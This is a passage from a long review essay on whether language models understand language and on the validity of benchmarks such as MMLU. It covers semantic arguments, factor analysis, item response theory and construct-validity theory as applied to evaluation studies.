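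Zimmerman and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote, so they make no claims about what the internal representations are like or whether they resemble a person's. A failure could mean that the model never represented the rule or that it couldn't produce the right symbols. They also separate having a meaning from being able to reason with it, and tested only the first. The results got much worse as the answers looked less like English, which suggests that the models' grasp of grammatical relations still depended on familiar symbols.

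How much the study refutes also depends on what counts as a surface pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues say that if patterns can be as abstract as we like, then everything the models did was pattern matching. Someone who defines patterns that broadly can accept all of the results and still say that models just match patterns, but it is then hard to say what "just" adds. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, make a similar complaint about calling models "just next-token predictors". They want critics to name the ability they think models lack and show that models lack it.

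These findings are compatible with the potemkin results, because one study tested whether a model ever abstracts and the other tested whether it does so dependably. GPT-4o, which was tested in both, could follow some rules it had never seen but failed to apply others it could define. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls this mixture "fractured understanding" and argues that a single system can combine memorized patches with real understanding. On that view, a correct answer about one concept is little evidence that the model understands a neighboring one.

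### Form without meaning

Bender had already made a more basic argument with Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which doesn't depend on how well models do on tests. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as a relation between these forms and something outside language. In their notation, meaning is a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. A system trained only on text gets many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so they argue that it can't learn how the two are connected.

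They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies, although it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult, it can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no idea what to say.

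Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle such requests far better, which seems to count against the prediction that the octopus would fail. One possible defense of the prediction is that the internet has plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller allow that a system could do well by memorizing responses, but they think it would eventually fail because people keep finding new things to say.

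They would accept a test that requires a system to connect language with something else. A system that had learned what Java code means could run a program, and one that had learned English could say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Success would count against their argument only if the system had learned from form alone, because they accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures, or from programs paired with their correct outputs.

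Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Even if they are right, their conclusion may not apply to the many current models that also train on images and on tasks with checkable results.

It also means that the made-up languages would probably not persuade Bender and Koller. Those tasks turn one set of symbols into another, and Bender and Koller discuss a similar case. They say that if a system trained only on unpaired text in two languages could translate as well as other systems, this would seem to contradict their view. But they add that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because they could give the same reply to any text-only result, no such result could settle the matter.

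### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Another tradition in philosophy, conceptual role semantics, holds that a concept gets much of its meaning from its connections with other concepts. On this view, understanding "haiku" means knowing that a haiku is a poem, that it has three lines and that adding a fourth would spoil it. The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this theory to language models in 2022. They argued that models could have learned many of these connections from text without seeing what the words refer to.

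On this view, the tests in this section can count as direct evidence about understanding. The "-qw" ending has no meaning beyond the role the instructions give it, so a model that uses it correctly throughout a translation has learned at least part of its meaning. Potemkins are evidence against full understanding, because a model that defines a rhyme scheme but accepts poems that break it has missed some of the connections. Understanding is then a matter of degree, and an evaluator would learn more from many linked questions about one concept than from one question about each of many concepts.

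A related view, often associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that the meaning of a word lies in its use. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, take up a famous difficulty for it, which the philosopher Saul Kripke raised in 1982. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Everything you have done so far fits addition, but it also fits "quaddition", written "quus":

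> *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

You are asked for 68 + 57 and answer 125. A skeptic asks what in your past use of "+" shows that you meant "plus" rather than "quus", a rule that matches addition on every sum you have done before but gives 5 here. More examples don't help, because any finite number of them also fits another strange rule.

This difficulty affects people as much as models, since no finite exam can logically rule out every strange rule. Exams work for people because people don't in fact adopt rules like "quus" or the one about river haikus, and the argument about keystones depends on this. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether models do. Bender and Koller would object to the starting point, because they take "use" to mean what people do with words in the world, not how words are distributed in a collection of texts.

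Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a fixed set of questions can never establish that a model has learned a rule. They want evaluators to check whether a model can state a general rule, apply it to new values and keep applying it as the problems grow. In one experiment, models added numbers almost perfectly up to the lengths in their training data but failed abruptly on longer ones. A person who understands addition makes more mistakes on long sums but doesn't suddenly lose the ability. Passing a test on unfamiliar problems would be better evidence than a high score on familiar ones, but by Barman and colleagues' own argument it still couldn't prove that the model has learned the rule.

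### Whether there is only one kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, survey the dispute over whether models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. They don't offer their own definition or test of understanding. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they conclude that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding" and that a machine's understanding may differ from a person's.

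So no single result would show understanding in general. A perfect score on the invented languages and correct answers about a photograph would be evidence of different modes of understanding. A failure that no person would make, such as defining a rhyme and then missing it, could mean that a model understands less than a person or that it understands differently. To tell which, researchers would have to say in advance what a different kind of understanding allows a model to do and where it should fail.

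## Can statistics show which ability a benchmark measures?

A single score does not show which ability produced it. Scores from many models on many tests are more informative, because they show how closely scores on different tests are correlated. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out what such correlations can prove, and several research groups have now applied their methods to language models.

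### Two abilities in two formats

Scores on two tests may correlate because the tests measure the same ability or because they share something else, such as their format. For example, scores on two multiple-choice tests might correlate because some models handle answer letters better than others. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate these two explanations. The tester measures at least two abilities, each in at least two formats, and puts all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

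Suppose evaluators test many models on grammar and on history, first with multiple-choice questions and then with questions that the models answer in their own words. With invented numbers, the matrix might look like this:

| | Grammar, multiple choice | Grammar, own words | History, multiple choice | History, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Grammar, own words | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
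| History, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | |
| History, own words | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The figures of 0.80 are correlations between two sittings of the same test. They should be the highest in the table, because only luck differs between the sittings. The correlations between tests of the same ability in different formats should come next. Here they are 0.60, which is evidence of convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires them to be higher than the correlation between grammar and history tests in the same format, which is 0.50. The correlation should be lowest when both the ability and the format differ, and here it is 0.30.

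These numbers come from three assumptions. Ability accounts for 60% of the differences between models on each test, skill with the format for 20% and luck for 20%. Grammar ability and knowledge of history correlate at 0.5. Skill with one format is unrelated to everything else. Under these assumptions, two grammar tests in different formats correlate at 0.60. A grammar test and a history test correlate at 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 in different formats and at 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 in the same format.

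If format accounted for 60% of the differences in scores and ability for only 20%, the two grammar tests would correlate at 0.20. Grammar and history tests in the same format would correlate at 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.70, so a high score on the multiple-choice grammar test would mostly reflect skill at multiple choice. An evaluator with only the two multiple-choice tests would see one correlation, 0.50 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, and could not tell how much of it came from the format.

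### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labeled each benchmark with the ability or behavior its makers said it measured. They couldn't fill in a complete matrix, because the benchmarks weren't designed to pair every ability with every format. Seventeen were capability benchmarks, labeled reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization, and 39 were safety benchmarks, with seven labels such as bias and refusal. MMLU was labeled knowledge, despite having "language understanding" in its name, as were a medical exam and three other question-answering tests.

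They then removed eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't trust. Four were saturated, and on the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model gave its answer in the expected form. For example, bAbI's instructions required a one-word reply, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions was a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions got these questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

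Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability tests with the same label agreed no better, on average, than those with different labels. The difference was zero to two decimal places once they left out summarization, which was an outlier. It was also about zero separately for models released before and after October 2024. Knowing that two tests are both labeled as knowledge tests therefore doesn't help predict how similarly they will rank models.

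The method did find differences elsewhere, and can evidently detect them when they are large enough. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at −0.42 with tests of whether they avoid refusing harmless ones. Models that did better on the first kind of test tended to do worse on the second, so the two kinds clearly measure different things.

But the result for capabilities could arise because the tests all measure the same ability or because they measure different abilities that improve together as models get better. The models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and very large models usually beat very small ones at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for such a general difference. Their labels are also broad. "Reasoning" covers school math, logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and deciding whether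 two database records describe the same item. Tests this varied could agree poorly with one another even if each measured a particular skill well.

None of the 56 benchmarks was a grammar test. The closest label was comprehension, which had three tests. One of them, BoolQ, was saturated, which left NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, and RAFT, which asks models to sort texts into categories. The study therefore can't show whether MMLU measures something different from command of a language.

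Researchers can also check whether a benchmark has the right label by taking its average correlation with tests under a different label, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracting its average correlation with tests under its own label. Desai and colleagues did this for BBQ, a test of social bias with questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could answer "John" because of social bias or poor reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. The same calculation could show whether MMLU ranks models more like knowledge tests or more like grammar tests, if the data included grammar tests.

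### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues also tried to predict the correlation between two tests from whether they shared a label and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with a fixed answer key, and free response judged by another language model. In their equation, a shared format had a weight of 0.275 and a shared label 0.138. When they distinguished only between tests with and without a judge model, the weight for format rose to 0.526 and that for label fell to about zero.

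These figures have little bearing on knowledge tests. The calculation covered only tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. According to the paper's list of scoring methods, every test in the calculation that used a judge model was a refusal test, and only one refusal test did not use one. The effect of using a judge is therefore almost impossible to separate from the effect of testing refusal. Multiple-choice tests and free-response tests with a fixed key, the usual formats for exam questions, did not form clearly separate groups.

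The bias tests come closer to a proper matrix, because several measure both gender and race bias. A benchmark's gender score correlated much more strongly with its own race score than with other benchmarks' gender scores, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. The design of these tests evidently affected the scores far more than the kind of bias they were supposed to measure.

### One trait or two?

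Average scores don't show which questions a model got right. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, uses the answers to individual questions. Its simplest formula gives the probability that a model *m* answers a question *i* correctly:

> *P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − *b*ᵢ))

Here θₘ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty, both estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When the two are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when the ability is one unit above the difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above.

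The formula offers a way to check whether two tests measure one ability or two. Suppose a model answers hard history questions correctly but fails easy grammar questions. No single value of θ can fit both results, because a value high enough for the history questions also predicts success on the grammar questions. Separate values of θ for history and grammar would fit both.

Desai and colleagues made this comparison for pairs of benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. They hid 20% of the results, estimated abilities and difficulties from the rest, and predicted the hidden results, first with one shared ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table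 shows the average gain from using separate abilities:

| Pair of tests | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| A knowledge test and a reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Assuming that two tests measure separate abilities helped less when one tested knowledge and the other reasoning than when both tested reasoning. Desai and colleagues conclude that the tests don't distinguish between knowledge and reasoning. The very small gain for pairs of knowledge tests suggests that these tests have something in common. But the difference between 0.002 and 0.011 is slight, and the reasoning tests are too mixed to be a good comparison.

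The simple formula also ignores guessing. It allows a very weak model's accuracy to fall toward zero, although blind guessing on four options would earn 25%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, uses a fuller version:

> *P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*))

The new terms are *c*, the chance of guessing correctly, and *a*, how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing on MMLU, except that the curve replaces the share of answers the model knows. On a four-option question whose difficulty equals the model's ability, the probability of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

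Such formulas are useful to a benchmark's makers. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that an ordinary average treats all questions as interchangeable, whereas these methods can give more weight to the informative ones. They can also identify questions that strong models get wrong more often than weak models do, which could result from a mistake in the answer key.

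However, the methods need many test-takers. MMLU has 15,908 questions, each with its own difficulty to estimate, and far fewer models have taken it. Researchers who compare many benchmarks therefore usually average each model's question scores within each benchmark, then apply factor analysis, which works with continuous scores instead of right and wrong answers.

### Evidence for a general factor

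Factor analysis assumes that each test score is the sum of two parts:

> score = loading × ability + error

Scores and abilities are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading measures how closely the score follows the ability. The error covers everything specific to the test, including its wording and luck. If the errors on two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in models' scores on that test that the ability explains, which is 81% and 64% in this example.

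Researchers see only the scores, so they look for loadings that would reproduce the observed correlations. If one ability can't reproduce them, they add a second with its own set of loadings, then perhaps a third. These statistical abilities are called factors. If grammar were distinct from knowledge, grammar tests should have high loadings on one factor and knowledge tests on another.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence to explain this. A single dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores, and it accounts for a larger share of the differences in language models' scores.

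David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published one of the main studies in 2024. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, with an average loading of 0.81.

Their attempt to find separate abilities is more relevant to MMLU. They sorted the tests into categories from a theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, domain-specific knowledge, and reasoning about new problems, but a statistical model with these categories did not fit the data. The one that fit had a general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. The two abilities may go together in language models. But most of the tests came from MMLU, so it may instead be that exam questions cannot separate them.

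*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzes newer results from 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper concludes that many current benchmarks measure the same thing and proposes three tests adapted from neuropsychology. These involve abstract patterns, a search for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by an unstated rule.

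Even on these tests, ten models' average scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. The picture version of the pattern test was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09, though with so few models that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. Still, it shows how an average can correlate strongly with general performance even if one of its parts does not.

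In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) found the strongest general factor. A single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two math tests and a programming test.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. As Kearns explains, this method has no separate term for error, so its dimensions also reflect the peculiarities of individual tests.

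The percentage is also largely another way of expressing the average correlation. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variation:

> share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

If every pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.90, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in scores. It would explain 25% even if the tests were completely unrelated. A large share shows that the tests rank models similarly, which the correlations already showed, but it doesn't explain why.

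### Is the general factor breaking up?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date, using all five benchmarks except GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among models released after that. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models that write out long chains of reasoning, because these improved more at some tasks than at others.

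The last group contained only four models, so their scores can differ along at most three independent dimensions, and the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were pure noise. Krakauer says there is too little data to confirm a second factor. When he analyzed models from all periods together, the first component still accounted for about 93% of the variation on the same four tests.

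Saturation could also lower the correlations between benchmarks, even if the abilities themselves have not become more separate. Once most models score above 90% on MMLU and on school math, the remaining differences between them come mostly from luck and faulty questions.

Krakauer then looked for smaller groups of tests by subtracting the first component from every score and correlating what was left. Competition math and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and school math and programming at 0.53. MMLU belonged to no group, and its correlations were −0.35 with competition math, −0.15 with GPQA Diamond and −0.40 with programming. This does not necessarily mean that MMLU measures something the other tests do not.

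But subtraction by itself creates negative correlations. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero. If one is positive, the others must be negative on balance. For five equally correlated tests, the average correlation between remainders is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. MMLU's negative correlations are therefore close to what subtraction alone would produce, and the two positive correlations are more informative. All the observed correlations come from 19 models.

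### What could produce a general factor

A general factor is a pattern in scores, and a single ability that varies between models is only one possible cause of it. Spearman thought of general intelligence as a kind of mental energy that people use in every task. A language model might likewise have a general skill at working out what a question requires. If such a skill existed, improving it should raise scores on all the tests.

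The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without a general ability. Suppose a model has 100 unrelated small skills, each test uses 60 of them, and any two tests share 36. If all the skills matter equally, any two tests correlate at 36/60, or 0.60. Factor analysis then finds a strong general factor, even though no single skill is used in every test. MMLU and a grammar test could likewise correlate because both require a model to read instructions and choose between options.

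According to a later theory, mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow. A model that reads better may learn more facts from its training text, and knowing more facts may help it interpret later text. The two abilities would then become correlated during training even if they started out unrelated.

A more ordinary explanation is model size, since larger language models may score better on many unrelated tests. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Kearns examined the effect of model size using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much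 of it remains.

Steady progress could have the same effect, because newer models are better at almost everything than older ones. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. MMLU scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year and competition math scores by about 34. When he removed these trends, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five tests remained positive.

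Adjusting for size or date helps test whether two abilities still correlate among models of similar size or age. It doesn't show how much of the general factor is an artifact. If a larger network makes a model better at understanding questions, subtracting the effect of size also removes part of that improvement. Similarly, a ten-year-old knows more words than a five-year-old, even though age explains much of the difference.

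Shared training data is harder to adjust for. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and a developer who adds carefully edited text may improve a model's factual knowledge and its grammar together. Krakauer raises this possibility but cannot test it with his data, because researchers would need models trained on deliberately different collections. Developers also work to improve their scores on several popular benchmarks at once, which is less of a problem with human intelligence tests.

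These explanations can all be partly true. Each would produce much the same general factor, so we can't tell from its size which one matters most.

### Separating size from ability

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for model size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as something that influences ability and ability as something that influences scores:

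> ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder
>
> score = loading × ability + error

Because of the logarithm, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters counts as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion. The remainder lets two language models of the same size differ in ability. The statistical model has five abilities, each with its own weight for size, so one may improve early as language models grow and another only in the largest.

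Kearns also transformed the scores before the analysis, because accuracy can't rise in a straight line forever. His transformation is based on this quantity, where *c* is again the accuracy from guessing:

> log((accuracy − *c*) / (1 − accuracy))

On a test with two options, improving from 75% to 80% adds 0.41 to this value, while improving from 90% to 95% adds 0.81. This difference reflects how the last few points are usually the hardest to gain.

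In an ordinary factor analysis of the original scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. It was the most important factor for 15 of the 19 tasks, and size explained about 47% of the differences between language models on this factor. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as evidence that the single dominant factor was an illusion caused by size.

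His own comparison shows that transforming the scores had already split the dominant factor before he added size. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. The factors in these models can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still underlie them. The thesis shows that a dominant factor can depend on how researchers scale the scores, but it doesn't show that size was responsible for that factor.

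Including size improved the statistical model's Akaike and Bayesian information criteria by about 3,300 points each on the transformed scores. These criteria measure how probable the model makes the data, with a penalty for each extra number it has to estimate. But measures of how closely the model reproduces the correlations became slightly worse. One of them, for which 0 is a perfect fit, rose from 0.062 to 0.068.

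Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new task. He estimated abilities from 18 of the 19 tasks. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to estimate how scores depended on those abilities, and then predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components, and 3.56 for predictions from size alone.

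The structured model is a large improvement over size alone, but its improvement over the rival method could easily be luck, and a statistical test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.64). It did better than the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a fair coin flipped 19 times would land heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. About 70% of the difference in average error came from a single task, Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person could have done something given the rest of their schedule. The sample also includes closely related versions of the same models, so it provides less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

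One of the 19 tasks, Hyperbaton, does test grammar, by asking which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order ("a big old red car", not "a red old big car"). The structured model's error on this task was 2.47, the third highest of the 19, so scores on the other tasks were poor predictors of which language models would do best on it. This weakly suggests that adjective order is partly separate from the other abilities. But the structured model's error on the lower-scoring 80% of language models was ordinary for this task, and the transformation greatly magnifies small differences near a perfect score.

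### When a correlation is misleading

Two abilities can be different even if they correlate almost perfectly. Among finished models, grammar scores might correlate closely with scores on stories about false beliefs because larger models do better at both. But OLMo 2 learned grammar much earlier in its training than it learned to handle such stories, and a comparison of finished models could have missed that difference. Developers can also find differences by changing one part of a model's training and measuring the effect. If extra training on medical facts raised a model's MMLU score but left its grammar unchanged, the two abilities would be at least partly separate.

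A low correlation can be misleading too. Reliability is the correlation between two sittings of the same test, and unreliable tests correlate poorly with everything:

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at only 0.5. Low reliability is especially likely to weaken correlations between short tests, such as AraLingBench's set of syntax questions.

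Factor analysis also depends on people to name the factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models and found three factors, which they named language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. According to Kearns, questions about stored facts loaded highly on the comprehension factor, as did reading tests. Another researcher could reasonably have named it knowledge, and the same calculations would then have seemed to support a different claim about what the tests measure.

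The number of factors also changes with the choice of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports several stable skills where earlier studies had found one broad factor for language understanding. These skills include general language understanding and the handling of long documents. Like the study of round-trip translation, the paper compares its results with users' votes.

### Abilities that no test measures

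An ability that affects none of the tests has a loading of zero on all of them and contributes nothing to their correlations, so no analysis of the scores can find it. Even if the ten benchmarks in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues all measured one ability perfectly, we might still learn nothing from them about whether the models use the right verb endings in Luxembourgish. If a general factor accounts for 75% of the variation on ten tests, that figure applies only to those tests, not to everything a model can do.

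The study by Burnell and colleagues suggests what researchers may find when they include more direct tests of language. Several of its tasks measured how well models predicted ordinary text, and these tasks formed the language modeling factor, which correlated at only 0.43 with the comprehension factor. The researchers could not have found this factor using only exam questions. The evidence is weak because the sample was small, the statistical model fitted the data poorly, and predicting text involves much more than grammar.

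Adding questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Federiakin points out that broad abilities such as mathematical reasoning appear in endlessly many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions, however large, represents the whole ability. The thousands of questions in MMLU make its scores more reliable, but they all have the same format.

In existing studies, MMLU scores predict scores on many other tests of knowledge, math and programming, at least when the models differ widely in strength. These results don't show that MMLU measures language understanding, because the studies tested grammar very little or not at all. They also don't rule out that it does, since a test can reflect an ability that many other tests also require.

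Much of the data for a better study already exists. Desai and colleagues have published the individual answers of all 53 models, and they suggest that makers of new benchmarks run the same models and compare the results. Someone could add a grammar test in which models choose between sentences, another based on the number of errors in their writing, and a knowledge test without answer options. Together with MMLU, these would fill in the matrix from the beginning of this section.

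Even 53 models would leave a wide margin of error. If the models were all independent, a true correlation of 0.80 would usually produce an estimate between 0.68 and 0.88. The real margin would be wider because models from the same developer are not independent. The study could detect a large difference, such as a correlation of 0.9 between MMLU and the other knowledge test but only 0.5 between MMLU and the grammar tests, but it could not reliably distinguish 0.8 from 0.7. If all four tests correlated at about 0.9, knowledge and grammar might be one ability or might be separate abilities that improve together, and researchers would have to train models on different texts to find out.

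## What must a benchmark's makers show before they claim it measures understanding?

The makers of a benchmark must first say what they mean by understanding. They must then show that understanding explains high scores better than other causes, such as memorized facts or cues in the answer options. Most makers of language model benchmarks do only part of this work.

### What benchmark papers report

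In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed current benchmark practice. They began with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search and a filter based on GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

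| What the paper does | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) gave a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is not necessarily a fault, because researchers have not all agreed on a definition of understanding. Makers who choose one and state it clearly at least tell readers what the score is supposed to mean. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

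These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa that corrects for chance in the same way that MMLU scores are corrected for blind guessing. A kappa of 0.524 means that two reviewers agree about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question and 64% of the time on a question with four options. This agreement is only moderate, so the difference between 32.4% and 35.2% means little. The gap between the share of papers with definitions and the share with statistics is much too large for reviewers' disagreements to explain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

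Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which deal with four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Recommendations | What makers of a test of language understanding could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | define the phenomenon; justify the benchmark's construct validity | say whether understanding includes grammar, and score its parts separately |
| Construct underrepresentation | build a representative dataset; acknowledge the limits of reused data | choose texts and sentence structures systematically |
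| Construct-irrelevant variance | measure only the phenomenon; prepare for contamination; analyze errors | test factual knowledge separately, and check how many errors come from misreading |
| Luck | use statistical methods to compare models | report a margin of error with each score |

The advice on reused data is especially relevant to MMLU, whose questions came from existing exams and practice material. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score won't predict how it handles larger ones. Similarly, people who write anatomy exams have good reason to keep their sentences simple, because they want to test anatomy, not reading, so their questions may be a poor sample of difficult English.

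Bean and colleagues also apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Its makers said the problems required both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but Bean and colleagues would have liked them to assess how much each skill mattered. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school math questions, but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning.

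Benchmark makers have plenty of advice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports on a review that extracted 730 recommended practices from 52 studies, which differed even on what counts as an evaluation. A maker could follow dozens of these recommendations without knowing whether the resulting test is valid. Psychologists have three main theories of what makes a test valid.

### A network of related abilities

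In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things we can observe. They call this system a nomological network and say that at least some of its laws must lead to predictions researchers can check.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the tester claims the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can object that it might measure academic ambition, and the tester then needs more evidence. In their example, scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. They barely correlate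 with social class or career goals, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Makers of a test of language understanding would need a similar list of predictions. They might expect models with higher scores to translate more faithfully, to notice when one changed word reverses the meaning of a sentence, and to answer questions about events they have never read about. They might also expect scores to correlate less strongly with recall of isolated dates. If these predictions failed, the makers would have to change the test or their idea of understanding.

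Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on a test's validity. Suppose the makers define understanding as independent of factual knowledge, and scores on their benchmark correlate at 0.6 with a test of bare recall. Then at least 36% of the reliable variation in scores (0.6²) is unrelated to understanding as they define it, so understanding accounts for at most 64%. If the benchmark also correlates at 0.7 with a good reading test that requires no outside knowledge, understanding accounts for perhaps 49% or more (0.7²). This lower limit is tentative, because the two tests might also share something irrelevant, such as their format.

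This kind of validation works only for people who accept roughly the same network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others, while another includes hidden hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist may convince the first that the test measures something else. The same problem arises with language models. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, so a network of only text-based tests would not satisfy them, however well the results fitted together.

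### An argument from scores to decisions

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the construct to what people conclude from scores and how they use them. In Kane's version, the tester lists each inference that leads from a set of answers to the final conclusion or decision, along with the assumptions behind it, and then looks for evidence on each one.

The evidence a test needs depends on how its scores are used. Suppose a school gives children a readiness test and makes those with low scores wait a year before starting kindergarten. A correlation between scores and later grades would show that the test helps predict grades. To show that the delay helps, the school would need evidence that low-scoring children do better after waiting than they would have without the extra year.

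On this theory, the makers of a language benchmark would need to give different users different evidence. A researcher who wants to compare two training methods needs to know that a higher score reflects better comprehension. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patients' records also needs to know which mistakes the model makes and what harm they could do.

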